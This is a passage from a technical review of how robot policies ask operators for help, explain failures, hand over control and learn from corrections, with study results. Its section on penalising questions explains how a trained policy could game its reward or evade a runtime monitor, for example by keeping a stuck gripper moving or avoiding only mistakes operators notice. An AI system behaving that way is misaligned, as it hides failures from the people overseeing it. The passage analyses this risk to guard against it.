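A good message separates observations from diagnoses. The operator can check an observation such as "The gripper closed and the bowl did not rise" on the video, while a diagnosis such as "The bowl is too heavy" may be wrong. How long the robot can wait for an answer matters because a bowl can stay on a counter for an hour, but a pan can't stay on a hot stove. It also helps to state what the robot will do if nobody answers.

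*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) studied how a robot should word a request for help. Small wheeled robots assembled an IKEA table by following a 48-step plan, while a motion-capture system tracked every robot, person and part. Before and after each step, software compared the tracked positions with the conditions in the plan. If a robot should have been holding a table leg and wasn't, the software worked out what a person could do to fix the problem, then searched for a sentence that would get the person to do it.

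A search that simply picks the sentence that best fits the desired action never favors extra detail, because each added phrase multiplies the sentence's score by a factor of at most 1. "Give me the white leg" therefore always scores at least as well as "Give me the white leg that is on the black table", even if there are two white legs in the room and the operator can't tell from the shorter sentence which one the robot needs.

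The team therefore scored each sentence by the probability that a listener would understand it correctly:

score = fit to the desired action / total fit to all possible actions.

If the short sentence fits both legs equally well, at 0.9, its score is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. If the longer sentence fits the correct leg at 0.8 and the wrong one at 0.1, its score is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so the robot uses the longer sentence.

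In an online test, people saw a picture of the scene and a request, then chose which of five videos showed the right response. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Kind of request | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21.0% |
| Fixed template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47.0% |
| Sentence that best fits the action | 52.3% |
| Sentence most likely to be understood | 64.3% |
| Sentence written by a person | 94.0% |

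Modelling the listener helped, but more than a third of readers still misunderstood the robot's best sentences. Many confused the leg "near" the black table with the leg "under" it.

The team then had 16 people help the real robots while working on their own furniture assembly. Half heard only "Please help me", and the others heard the targeted requests. People helped without a mistake in 77.6% of cases with targeted requests and 57.1% with the vague one. They fulfilled 80% of targeted requests within the robots' 60-second limit, compared with 70.3% of vague ones, but with so few participants that difference could be due to chance. People who heard the vague request complained that they couldn't tell what the problem was, or even which robot had it.

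Language models now make such sentences far easier to write. The listener test is still useful because even a fluent sentence can describe two objects on the table equally well.

### Naming the cause of a failure

In the furniture study, motion capture gave the robots nearly complete information about what was wrong. Most robots have only cameras and a few sensors, so a model has to infer the cause of a failure.

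Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, trained a vision-language model to explain robot failures. To get enough failures, their software altered successful simulated movements in one of seven ways: the gripper failed to close, let go too early, went to the wrong position, turned the wrong way, didn't turn, did steps in the wrong order, or handled the wrong object. Because the software had caused each failure, it could supply the right explanation. This produced about 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks.

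AHA receives a grid of pictures from several cameras at successive moments. It outputs whether the current step succeeded and, if not, a reason, such as "The robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle". The table compares it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had five worked examples in its prompt. For the explanation score, another language model rated how closely each answer matched the reference explanation in meaning, so the score is not the share of correct explanations.

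| Test | Success or failure judged correctly, AHA | Same, GPT-4o | Explanation score, AHA | Same, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, same simulator | 70.2% | 61.1% | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| Different simulator | 100% | 97.1% | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Real robot | 64.3% | 57.1% | 0.465 | 0.418 |

Both models did much worse at explaining failures on the real robot. AHA had a larger lead on measures of shared wording. But in the two simulated tests, the same software produced the reference explanations and AHA's training examples, so its scores there partly reflect familiar phrasing. Its explanations also stay close to the seven kinds of failure it learned. A jar stuck to a shelf is not one of them, so AHA might well describe it as a bad grasp.

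In more recent work, the models that Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied most closely could diagnose a failed grasp from images only about a third of the time. In *CycleVLA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, to predict near the end of each subtask whether the robot was about to fail. When they stopped every simulated run at the first predicted failure, success fell from 89.3% to 79.7%, so about one run in ten would have succeeded despite the warning. They attribute this to sycophancy, in which a model asked to predict failure tends to confirm that there is one. A prompt such as "Explain what went wrong" could have the same effect.

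A wrong explanation can do more harm than none. An operator who reads that the grip is weak may tell the robot to grip the stuck jar harder and break it. With no explanation, the operator would at least have to look at the picture. The AHA experiments can't show how often this happens, because the explanations went to other programs, not people. The explanations did help a planner, which succeeded 36.7 percentage points more often with AHA's than with GPT-4o's, over three tasks with ten trials each. But a planner can test its next plan in a simulator before the arm moves, which an operator usually can't do.

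Showing the evidence beside the explanation would reduce the risk. For the stuck jar, the message could include a short clip, the force reading and two possible causes, so that the operator doesn't start from a single guess.

### Choosing an option or saying what to change

The easiest way for an operator to help is to choose from a list, as in KnowNo. This takes one tap, and a well-designed robot offers only options it can carry out. The list also needs an entry for "none of these".

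A spoken correction lets the operator suggest something that isn't on the list. In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a high-level policy gives short verbal instructions to a low-level policy. A spoken correction from the operator, such as "move a bit to the left", temporarily replaces the high-level policy's instruction. The operator doesn't have to touch the controls, but the low-level policy must already be able to turn the words into the right movement.

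Jeong and colleagues, whose second model rewords instructions for a VLA, also worked out when it should leave the wording alone. They defined the improvement from a new wording as

Δ = success rate with the new wording − success rate with the original instruction.

To measure Δ, the researchers generated 16 variations on a sequence of instructions, ran the robot with each one and counted the successes. The reworder learned from the sequences that helped most. Another network learned to predict Δ from the first camera image and the original instruction.

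That prediction can be wrong in unfamiliar scenes, so the team used conformal prediction to set a threshold from cases where rewording had lowered success. They aimed for the software to reword at most 10% of such cases. With a threshold of 0.15, the software rewords an instruction only when it predicts a gain of at least 15 percentage points.

| When the software rewords | Simulated success |
|---|---|
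| Always | 70.9% |
| When the predicted improvement is at least zero | 75.0% |
| When it passes the calibrated threshold | 76.0% |

Calibration had only a small effect on average success, but it prevented many harmful rewordings. Among simulated cases where rewording would do harm, the share the software reworded fell from 38.9% to 9.3%, and on the real arm it fell from 61.1% to 2.2%. In exchange, the software missed about a third of the simulated cases where rewording would have helped.

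Success in simulation was also higher when the model could change the wording during the task (75.0%) than when it reworded the instruction only once, at the start (71.3%). In one real trial, a person took a green cube back out of the blue basket where the robot had correctly put it. With the original instruction, the VLA then put the cube in the orange basket. The reworder changed the instruction to "Put the green block in the blue bin", and the robot corrected the mistake.

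An operator's correction doesn't have this protection. The improvement network uses information only from the start of the task, so it can't predict whether a particular sentence spoken halfway through will help.

### Words that break the policy

How software passes a correction to the VLA can matter more than what the correction means. *Think Only When Needed* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of OpenVLA on 500 simulated starting states, changing only the text the model received. The "standard form" of that text is a short sentence such as "put the black bowl on the plate".

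| Text given to the policy | Successes out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 499 |
| Standard form, correct | 497 |
| Standard form, wrong object | 497 |
| Standard form, wrong destination | 496 |
| Original instruction with relevant text added | 0 |
| Original instruction with meaningless text added | 0 |

Adding text to the instruction ruined the policy's performance whether or not the text made sense, probably because training had used only short instructions of one form. Naming the wrong object made no difference, which suggests that the robot ignored the noun and did its usual task, as in the swapped-noun trials. An operator who adds "careful, the rim is slippery" could therefore stop such a robot from working, and correcting the object's name might change nothing.

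This study took its extra text from stored demonstrations, but software passing on an operator's spoken correction would face the same problem. To solve this, the team converts the text to the standard form if it is compatible with the task, and otherwise restores the original instruction exactly. On a real arm running π0.5, this raised success from 79 to 118 out of 150 trials on one pick-and-place task. But the standard form can remove details the robot needs. When instructions mentioned drawers, cabinets or relative positions, the originals worked in 20 of 30 trials and the shortened versions in none.

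### Pointing at the picture

Tapping an object in the camera image avoids the confusion between "near" and "under". A depth camera can turn the tap into a 3D position, which the robot can use directly if it has a pick skill that accepts a marked object, like the one in HomeBody. A VLA that takes only ordinary images and text can't use the tap unless engineers train it on marked images or put software between the tap and the model.

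A tap also marks a spot in a single camera image. If someone moves the bowl before the answer reaches the robot, the same spot may now show a glass. The software should therefore track the marked object from frame to frame, or ask again if it loses track. A tap identifies an object but doesn't show how to grip it, so the operator may have to help with the movement itself.

### Steering with a joystick

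*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides the movement between a person and a VLA. The person says what to do, and the VLA, an unmodified π0.5, moves the arm towards the object. When the gripper is about to close or open, the system prompts the person to guide it with a joystick.

A small network uses the wrist camera image to estimate whether the gripper is about to grasp or release an object. It was trained on frames recorded in the two seconds before a grasp or release, and it classified 81.2% of test frames correctly. The system asks for help only if this estimate is high enough and the VLA's planned actions also include moving the gripper. The software then holds back the VLA's gripper command, shows a notice on the screen and sends a signal the user can feel through the joystick. Users can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

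Assistron asks for help with grasps and releases in general, much as a CoBot asked for help at every lift. It doesn't estimate whether a grasp will fail, which avoids the hard problem of failure detection but produces many calls for help.

While the person is steering, the joystick influences the VLA's action generator, which uses flow matching. Partway from noise to a finished action chunk, at time τ, the software uses the predicted direction v to estimate where a number a in the chunk will end up:

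â = a + (1 − τ)v.

It compares this estimate with the joystick command u and adds a correction g to the direction:

g = [(1 − τ)/τ] × (u − â) / [(1 − τ)²/((1 − τ)² + τ²) + σ²].

Here σ² is the assumed uncertainty in the person's command. For example, if τ = 0.5, a = 0.1 and v = 0.6, the number's estimated final value is 0.4. Suppose the joystick command is 0.2. If σ² is 0.5, g is −0.2 and the new estimate is 0.3, halfway between 0.4 and the command. If σ² is zero, g is −0.4 and the new estimate equals the command. Later steps update the result again.

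The simpler alternative is to let the VLA finish its chunk and then average it with the joystick command. This works badly when the VLA and the person steer around an obstacle on opposite sides, because the average can run into the obstacle. In a test with a grape and a drawer, guiding the generator produced significantly shorter paths than averaging or using the joystick alone.

In the main study, 17 able-bodied beginners had seven minutes to rearrange a table, which meant opening a drawer and putting four objects in their places.

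| Control | Subtasks completed | Average time | Share of time the user was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 96.3% | 305.9 s | 100% |
| VLA with spoken instructions | 13.7% | Timed out | Not reported |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 s | 56.5% |

Assistron did far better than the VLA alone. Compared with the joystick alone, it was slightly slower and completed slightly fewer subtasks, so its benefit was that users did less work. They were active for about 183 seconds instead of 306, a reduction of 40%. Song and colleagues say it halved active control time, which is consistent with these figures only if time spent speaking is excluded.

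Participants reported much less mental and physical effort with Assistron than with the joystick alone, but trusted it less. People who were slow with the joystick saved the most time. The team hopes to help people with motor impairments, none of whom took part in the study.

### Taking over completely

In a full takeover, the robot ignores the policy and follows the operator. This option is useful because operators got the most done in the joystick-only condition, although it also took the most effort. Takeover is also the right choice when the policy has the wrong goal, because guided generation assumes that the person wants a movement the VLA might plausibly have produced. If the VLA is heading for the wrong cup, the person has to steer against it. Song and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such conflicts and switch to direct control.

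A takeover also requires the most information. An operator choosing from a list can manage with one picture, but one driving the arm needs to see the gripper, the object and anything its elbow might hit.

### Handing over control

The arm may be moving or holding something when the operator takes over, so the robot should normally stop first and keep the gripper as it is. Opening the gripper would drop any object it holds. If the operator uses a joystick to set the arm's speed, the arm stays still while the joystick is centred. Other operators move a second arm, which the robot copies. If the two arms are 10 cm out of line when copying begins, the robot will try to jump 10 cm, so the software has to line them up first.

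Actions still waiting in a chunk are another hazard. A robot running π0.7 may have 25 actions left, enough for half a second of movement. At 20 cm per second, the arm would travel another 10 cm after the operator thought they had control. For a full takeover, the software should delete the remaining actions and bring the arm to a controlled stop.

Shared control needs a smoother transition. Assistron estimates how many actions the arm will carry out while the VLA computes the next chunk. It uses those actions to guide the start of the new chunk and the joystick command to guide the rest, so that the arm doesn't jerk at the transition. When the new chunk is ready, the software discards the part whose time has passed. This method and a faster version of the model let Assistron respond to the joystick about 15 times a second.

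A remote operator also has to deal with network delay. If video and commands each take 150 milliseconds to travel, an arm moving at 20 cm per second will be 6 cm past the position the operator saw by the time a command arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly. Stopping the arm before the handover removes this error at the start, and moving slowly afterwards keeps it small. Each reply should also include the timestamp of the picture it refers to, so that the robot can reject the reply if the scene has since changed.

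### Giving control back

Assistron returns control to the VLA once the user has completed the grasp or release and stopped steering, which saves a button press. But if the user intervened without being asked, letting go of the joystick is enough to return control, so the VLA could take over when the user has only paused to look at the scene. For a robot that can do damage, an explicit "resume" command seems safer.

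The next instruction has to account for what the operator did. If the operator opened the drawer, the planner should move on to the grape instead of repeating "open the drawer". In a related problem, Assistron's VLA stayed at an open drawer after the user had told it to fetch the grape, and the user had to steer the arm away before the VLA went for the grape.

The policy also needs to start from a position it can handle. Software can move the arm to a pose that was common in the training data, or measure how far the current situation is from that data, as VLA-FAIL does. Models with a memory, such as π0.7, can receive pictures from the previous few seconds. After a takeover, those pictures show the robot under the operator's control, and the software may have to clear them before the policy continues. It makes sense to carry out the first chunk of actions slowly while the operator is still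 watching. The operator's actions can later become training data.

### Trying again without a person

Robots can recover from some failures without a person. CycleVLA lets a robot return to an earlier subtask and try again. Ma, Lu and colleagues trained the VLA to output two extra numbers with every action, one for its progress through the current subtask and one for whether it should stop. When progress reaches 90%, GPT-5.2 uses two camera views and the list of subtasks to decide whether the robot should continue or return to the earliest subtask that would restore what is missing. If a grape has fallen out of the gripper, for example, the robot goes back to picking it up.

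The software clears the waiting actions and reverses the recorded arm movements until the arm is back where it started that subtask. The objects stay where they are, so the VLA has to find them again.

For the retry, the VLA generates eight possible action chunks, and the software chooses the one with the smallest average distance from all eight. For example, if three chunks would move the gripper 10, 11 and 20 cm, their average distances are 3.7, 3.3 and 6.3 cm, so the robot uses the 11 cm movement. The idea is that successful movements tend to resemble each other.

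In simulation, going back and retrying raised success from 89.3% to 95.3% for the same trained policy. On a real arm, with 15 trials for each of three tasks, success rose on every task:

| Task | Without retries | With CycleVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Hang a teapot on a holder | 73% | 87% |
| Put fruit on two plates | 87% | 93% |
| Put a can and a carton into cookware | 80% | 93% |

That is about five more successes in 45 trials, which is encouraging but could partly be luck. The team also deliberately disturbed the robot, for instance by swapping the grape for an eggplant just before the grasp, and CycleVLA recovered in about 80% of these trials. GPT-5.2's false warnings do less harm here than they would with an operator, because an unnecessary retry usually only takes extra time.

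Ma and colleagues note that the method assumes the robot can undo its actions. Moving the arm backwards won't put spilled water back in a glass, for example. Retrying also won't help much if the robot has misunderstood the instruction.

When a retry is safe, the choice between retrying and calling can come down to time. Let a retry take c seconds and succeed with probability s, and let a call cost h seconds of waiting and attention. Retrying first costs c + (1 − s)h on average, so it is better than calling immediately when

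c < s × h.

If a retry takes 15 seconds and works 60% of the time, and a call takes 60 seconds, the robot should retry, because 15 is less than 36 (60% of 60). If that retry fails and a second has only a 20% chance of working, the robot should call, because 15 is more than 12 (20% of 60). Possible damage also counts toward c. A 5% risk of breaking a jar valued at 600 seconds of work adds 30 seconds, which raises c to 45, so the robot should call without trying even the first retry.

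Waiting too long can also leave the operator unable to help, since in the RESCUE simulations the last recoverable moment often came early. A robot should therefore limit its retries and list them in its request for help, so that the operator doesn't waste time suggesting a grip that has already failed twice.

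## Learning from the help that was given

When an operator frees a stuck jar, the recording shows a movement that works. Developers can train the policy on such recordings, hoping that it will need less help over time. Without this training, the robot will probably need the same help with the next stuck jar.

### Why good demonstrations leave a robot helpless

A policy trained by imitation learns from people who do the task well. Their recordings contain few mistakes and therefore few examples of how to recover from one. If the gripper drifts 2 cm to the left of a bowl, the camera may show a view that is in none of the recordings. The policy is then more likely to make another error, which takes it further from its training data.

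Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how quickly these errors can add up. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy errs with probability ε at each step in the situations an expert would encounter. There are T chances to make a first error, and that error can spoil up to T steps. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow as fast as

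T × T × ε = T²ε.

With 200 steps and an error probability of 0.001, this worst-case limit is 40 mistakes. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be 0.2.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The partly trained policy controls the system, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would take. Software adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats the process. The training data then include the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train programs to steer in a kart-racing game and play Super Mario Bros.

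With enough rounds and data, the limit on the extra mistakes falls to roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the policy reaches and u is the most extra mistakes one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3 and the other numbers stay the same, the limit is 0.6 mistakes instead of 40. But u is small only when the expert can recover from the error. If the robot has broken a glass, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for ordinary imitation.

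DAgger is awkward for human experts because they have to say what they would do while the policy is driving. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that this can reduce safety and label quality. For example, a person who turns a steering wheel and sees no immediate response may turn it too far. In their human-gated version, the person decides when to take over and has full control while correcting the policy. This version did better than both DAgger and ordinary imitation in simulated and real driving tests.

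### The loop

Most later systems that learn from takeovers follow a similar loop:

1. **Run** the current policy on real tasks.
2. **Intervene** when the robot asks for help or a person sees it failing.
3. **Record** what the robot observed, what the policy proposed, what the person did, and how the run ended.
4. **Retrain** the policy on the old and new data.
5. **Redeploy** it after testing it and recalibrating its thresholds, then return to step 1.

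The recording should show who had control at each moment. The seconds before a takeover often contain the robot's mistake, and a policy trained to imitate the whole run would learn the mistake along with the correction.

### Learning from corrections, successes and failures

A correction covers only the part of a run in which the operator had control. RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence, also uses the parts the robot did alone, whether they went well or badly. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it in *π\*0.6* to train an earlier relative of π0.7.

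After each run, a person labels it a success or a failure. The software gives a reward of −1 for every step and a large penalty at the end of a failed run. A second network, the value function, learns to use the camera images and the instruction to predict the total remaining reward. In a run that is going well, this total is roughly minus the number of steps left.

The software can then estimate whether an action helped. Its advantage, A, compares the value function's predictions before and after the next 50 steps, which take one second:

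A = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps are left, and one second (50 steps) later it predicts 300. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps further ahead than expected. If it drops a box and the second prediction is 420, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 400 = −70.

During training, the VLA's text input includes "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" for each action. The team usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the data from the robot's latest runs counted as positive. The VLA learns from both kinds of action, but when the robot is in use, the software supplies the positive label to steer the VLA towards better actions. Many other reinforcement-learning methods need the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate with flow matching. RECAP avoids that calculation and can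 still learn from poor attempts, as *ExToken* (2026) also notes.

Human corrections get the positive label whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. That assumption may be optimistic, since people's corrections in the Q-OIL experiments were often no better than the robot's own actions. Physical Intelligence used expert operators, who may have done better, but doesn't report how good their corrections were.

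The table shows how much data the team collected and how throughput (successful tasks per hour) changed compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Runs without corrections | Runs with corrections | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up about 50% |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
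| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | About doubled |

The failure rate fell by about half for varied laundry and espresso. Success rates reached at least 90% on every task except varied laundry, where the team measured performance on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. For boxes, throughput fell after the first round and rose after the second. The company was testing its own model, but it used real robots, liquids and cloth, and tasks that take several minutes.

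The results don't show how much the corrections contributed, because no comparison removes only the corrections from the data. The T-shirt robot improved without corrections. In another test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text says this required no intervention data, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes collected for the experiment, so that result is hard to interpret.

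Amin and colleagues think corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything. Operators can correct large mistakes, but their takeovers disrupt the task and vary in quality, and corrections can't easily teach a robot to be faster. Giving useful corrections became difficult as the T-shirt robot approached the speed of an expert operator.

### Following people only where their corrections agree

A correction may be precise in only some respects. Someone guiding a phone charger into a socket has to get its position right, but may turn the robot's wrist differently each time. A policy that imitates every number in the recording also learns this accidental variation.

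*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats the two kinds of number differently. It leaves the VLA's parameters unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the actions the VLA proposes. Another network, the correction model, learns how a person would change each proposal. For every joint or direction of movement, it predicts the average corrected value â and the spread σ of people's corrections.

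The adjusting network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions a that lead to success. Training also pushes it to keep the following quantity below 0.3:

ρ = average of ((a − â)/σ)².

Suppose two joints are each 0.12 away from their predicted corrections. If σ is 0.2 for the first joint and 0.6 for the second, they contribute 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20. The same deviation counts nine times as much in the joint with the more consistent corrections. In the phone-charging data, the most variable joint also had about three times the spread of the most consistent one.

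The team compared BEE with two other methods that leave the VLA unchanged. RLT also uses human corrections but doesn't distinguish between consistent and variable ones. DSRL can't use corrections, and learns which noise samples to give the VLA so that flow matching produces better movements. Each method had 90 episodes of robot data per real task and 45 for the simulated task of placing a bowl on a plate. The success rates come from three rounds of 20 trials per task, without human help. The last two columns show the share of control steps that a person took over during training.

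| Task | VLA before | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Human control, RLT | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
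| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% | 49.0% | 30.5% |

The snack task result is the most impressive, because the VLA had never succeeded at that task before. The averages depend on the amount of data. With about three times as much online data, RLT reached 96.7% on the charger task. The charger and cloth scores measure only the final, delicate part of each task. On the cloth task, a person had control for most of BEE's training. The VLA had already been trained on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task.

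The team also tried DAgger on the charger task, but imitating the operator's corrections lowered success from 90.0% to 63.3%.

BEE assumes that consistent corrections are worth following. If an operator always lifts the charger higher than necessary, the correction model will learn that habit with a small σ, and training will keep the policy close to it. Corrections from several people might expose such habits, but Zhao and colleagues leave multiple operators to future work. They also caution that the predicted spread is less reliable where there are few corrections.

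### A memory instead of new parameters

R2-VLA can use corrections without retraining the VLA, by adding them to the memory of demonstrations that the VLA retrieves from before it acts. When the robot asks for help, the software saves the current observation and the expert's action, then adds these pairs to the memory at the end of a round of work. If the robot later encounters a similar scene, it may retrieve the correction as an example.

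A bad correction is easier to remove from the memory than from a trained network, because someone can delete its entry. However, the software searches the memory by comparing overhead camera images, without using the instruction, so it may retrieve a correction for moving the white bowl when the operator has asked for the blue one.

A larger memory changes the robot's actions and uncertainty scores even though the VLA's parameters stay the same. Liu and colleagues prove that R2-VLA's limit on task failures can still hold if the software recalibrates the asking threshold after every update. The calibration runs must be new and sampled independently from the same kind of tasks the robot will face in the next round.

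The proof divides the permitted error probability among the rounds, so with an overall probability of 5%, four rounds get 1.25% each. With an 80% success target and ten candidate thresholds, each tested on 200 calibration runs, a candidate can fail at most 23 of them, compared with 25 if there is only one round. That is only slightly stricter, but every update requires 2,000 new runs with an expert available. This is practical in a simulator but would take months in a kitchen.

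In the simulated tests with π0-FAST, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less often as its memory grew. After the first update, success rates met or exceeded their targets. The expert was again a trained policy, so the memory contained no mistakes by tired or distracted people.

### Does help make itself unnecessary?

R2-VLA's results support the claim that help reduces the need for later help, at least in simulation, because success rose as the help rate fell. BEE's results show that after a period of human correction, a robot can do much better alone on the task it practised. Amin and colleagues report success and throughput but not how often people had to intervene, so their results don't test the claim directly.

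A robot should never stop asking for some kinds of help, such as which of three apples a person wants. If it learns from past answers that the person usually means the nearest one, it may ask less often and bring the wrong apple without warning.

A falling intervention rate is therefore weak evidence by itself. The invented figures below show four ways the number of answered requests could fall by half. At the start, 100 of 1,000 runs would fail without help. The robot asks for help in 80 of those runs and in 20 that would have succeeded. Assume the operator rescues every failing run in which they answer a request.

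| What changed | Requests sent | Requests answered | Failures that still happen | Success on a fixed test without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 20 | 90% |
| The robot improved | 50 | 50 | 10 | 95% |
| The tasks became easier | 50 | 50 | 10 | 90% |
| The operator became tired | 100 | 50 | 60 | 90% |
| The monitor went quiet | 50 | 50 | 60 | 90% |

The fixed test shows whether the robot has improved or its tasks have become easier. It should use the same tasks and starting scenes each time, with nobody helping and none of its examples in the training data. The mix of tasks can change the help rate even when the robot stays the same. In R2-VLA's tests with π0-FAST, leaving out the longest LIBERO tasks would reduce the average help rate from 49.0% to 43.2% of steps.

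Comparing the number of requests sent with the number answered shows whether the operator is keeping up. This doesn't work when operators decide for themselves when to step in, because there may be no request to count. In that case, a second person could review some of the recordings and mark when they would have intervened.

To find out whether the monitor has begun to miss more failures, someone has to check runs in which the robot did not ask for help. In the invented example, the failure rate in those runs rises from about 2% to 6%. A random sample of 100 would contain about two failures at the lower rate and six at the higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 400 runs, the expected numbers are about 9 and 25, a much clearer difference.

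BEE's rate is the share of control steps that a person took over during training, so it doesn't predict how often a finished robot would call an operator. It doesn't measure how good the resulting policy is either. During DAgger's training on the charger task, a person controlled only 7.8% of steps, less than with BEE, but the resulting policy was much worse. Zhao and colleagues warn that the two rates aren't directly comparable, which is another reason to also report how often the robot succeeds without help.

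### Recalibrating after retraining

Retraining the model invalidates a conformal threshold, even if the kitchen, the objects and the instructions stay the same, because the threshold was calibrated on scores from the old model.

In the earlier example of asking before acting, the robot kept every option with a confidence of at least 0.28, and the correct option fell below that level in about 10% of cases. Suppose retraining makes the planner more confident, so that its top option always scores at least 0.90. Only that option then passes the old threshold, so the robot never asks for help, which would look like an improvement on a chart of help rates. But if the top option is right 80% of the time, the robot is wrong in 20% of cases, twice the error rate the operator was promised.

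How much of the calibration set can be reused with a new model depends on what it contains. For a planner that chooses a single step, the installer may be able to run the new model on the same labelled scenes and compute a new threshold, as long as the model wasn't trained on them. A monitor's calibration set consists of complete runs, and the new policy may move differently from the start, so the robot has to do the tasks again. A monitor such as SAFE also depends on the VLA's internal values, so it may need retraining before it can be calibrated.

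The operator's corrections make a poor calibration set because they come mostly from moments when the robot needed help. Once the policy has trained on them, its scores for those moments may also look better than its scores for new ones.

Calibration that limits missed failures, such as VLA-TuG's, requires failed runs, which become harder to collect as robots improve. A robot that fails in 30% of its runs produces 100 failures in about 330 runs, but one that fails in 5% needs about 2,000. Operators further reduce the number of failed runs when they step in, and each rescue leaves it unclear whether the robot would have recovered alone.

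### What happens if asking is penalised

Every question takes time, so a developer may want the reward to penalize that time. RECAP's reward would do this automatically for a robot that could ask questions, if each step spent waiting for an answer counted as −1. π\*0.6 wasn't trained to ask operators for help, but a later model trained with RECAP might be.

Suppose a question costs 1 and a failure costs 10. If an action succeeds with probability q and asking always leads to success, the policy gets the best average reward by asking when

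(1 − q) × 10 > 1,

which means whenever q is below 0.90. This works as intended if the training data record every failure. If the people who label the runs miss 70% of the failures, the average recorded cost of a failure is only 3, and the policy learns to ask only when q is below about 0.67. It would then act alone on a task where it fails three times in ten.

The effect would be strongest for failures that are hard to see, such as a cracked jar or an item in the wrong closed box. It can occur without the policy intending to hide these failures, because training rewards the policy more for going ahead than for asking.

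Penalising alarms could have a similar effect. A policy trained to avoid alarms from RESCUE's monitor for motionless grippers could learn to keep its gripper moving while it is stuck. If a monitor instead measures disagreement between action chunks, a policy that consistently plans to pick up the wrong object would avoid the penalty. Zhao and colleagues mention methods that use human interventions as a reward signal. A policy trained this way could improve its score by avoiding only the mistakes that operators notice.

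Developers can reduce the risk by discouraging questions only after a condition on failures or correct actions is met, as R2-VLA and CoFineLLM do. Both depend on accurate labels for failures or correct actions. Keeping the runtime monitor's score out of the reward also helps, because the policy then has no direct incentive to lower it, as does having people check some of the runs in which the robot never asked.

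## One operator and many robots

A robot that needs a full-time operator saves little labour, but if it asks for help only occasionally, its operator can help other robots between requests and the saving can be much larger. The number of robots one person can serve depends partly on how often they ask for help and how long each request takes, and partly on how well people respond after a long wait between requests.

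### The fan-out estimate

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out in 2003. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding robot swarms, gives the formula as

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

NT is the neglect time, how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT is the interaction time, how long the operator spends on the robot at each intervention. If a robot works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, fan-out is 30/2 + 1 = 16. Helping the other 15 robots takes 30 minutes, and by then the first one needs help again.

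Neglect time is easy to overestimate for robots that ask for help. It equals the time between requests only if the robot works acceptably until it asks. If a robot asks every 30 minutes but starts packing the wrong item every 10 minutes without detecting the mistake, its neglect time is 10 minutes and its fan-out is 6. Even a fan-out of 6 assumes that the operator finds the mistakes, which requires checking robots that haven't asked for help.

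Interaction time also includes the time the operator needs to understand the situation. An extra minute spent finding the right camera and working out what happened reduces fan-out from 16 to 11.

Older experiments measured much lower values. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. By the formula, each robot took up about 43% of the operator's time if it could plan and 60% if it couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes studies by Olsen and Wood in which people sent simulated robots to search an area. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though the researchers expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

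### When several robots call at once

Fan-out assumes that the robots take turns. In practice, two may call within the same minute, and then nobody calls for a quarter of an hour. A simple random queue allows for this. Suppose each of N robots calls every 30 minutes on average and help takes an average of 2 minutes, with both times varying randomly around their averages. The operator's load is

ρ = N × 2/30,

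and the average wait before help begins is

W = 2 × ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes.

Going from 10 robots to 14 raises ρ from 0.67 to 0.93 and the wait from 4 minutes to 28. At 15 robots the formula gives no finite wait, even though the fan-out estimate was 16.

However, this model greatly overstates long waits because it assumes that calls keep arriving at the same rate however many robots are already waiting. A waiting robot makes no new calls, so the queue partly limits itself. The standard model for a fixed number of machines and one repairer takes this into account. The probability that no robot needs help is

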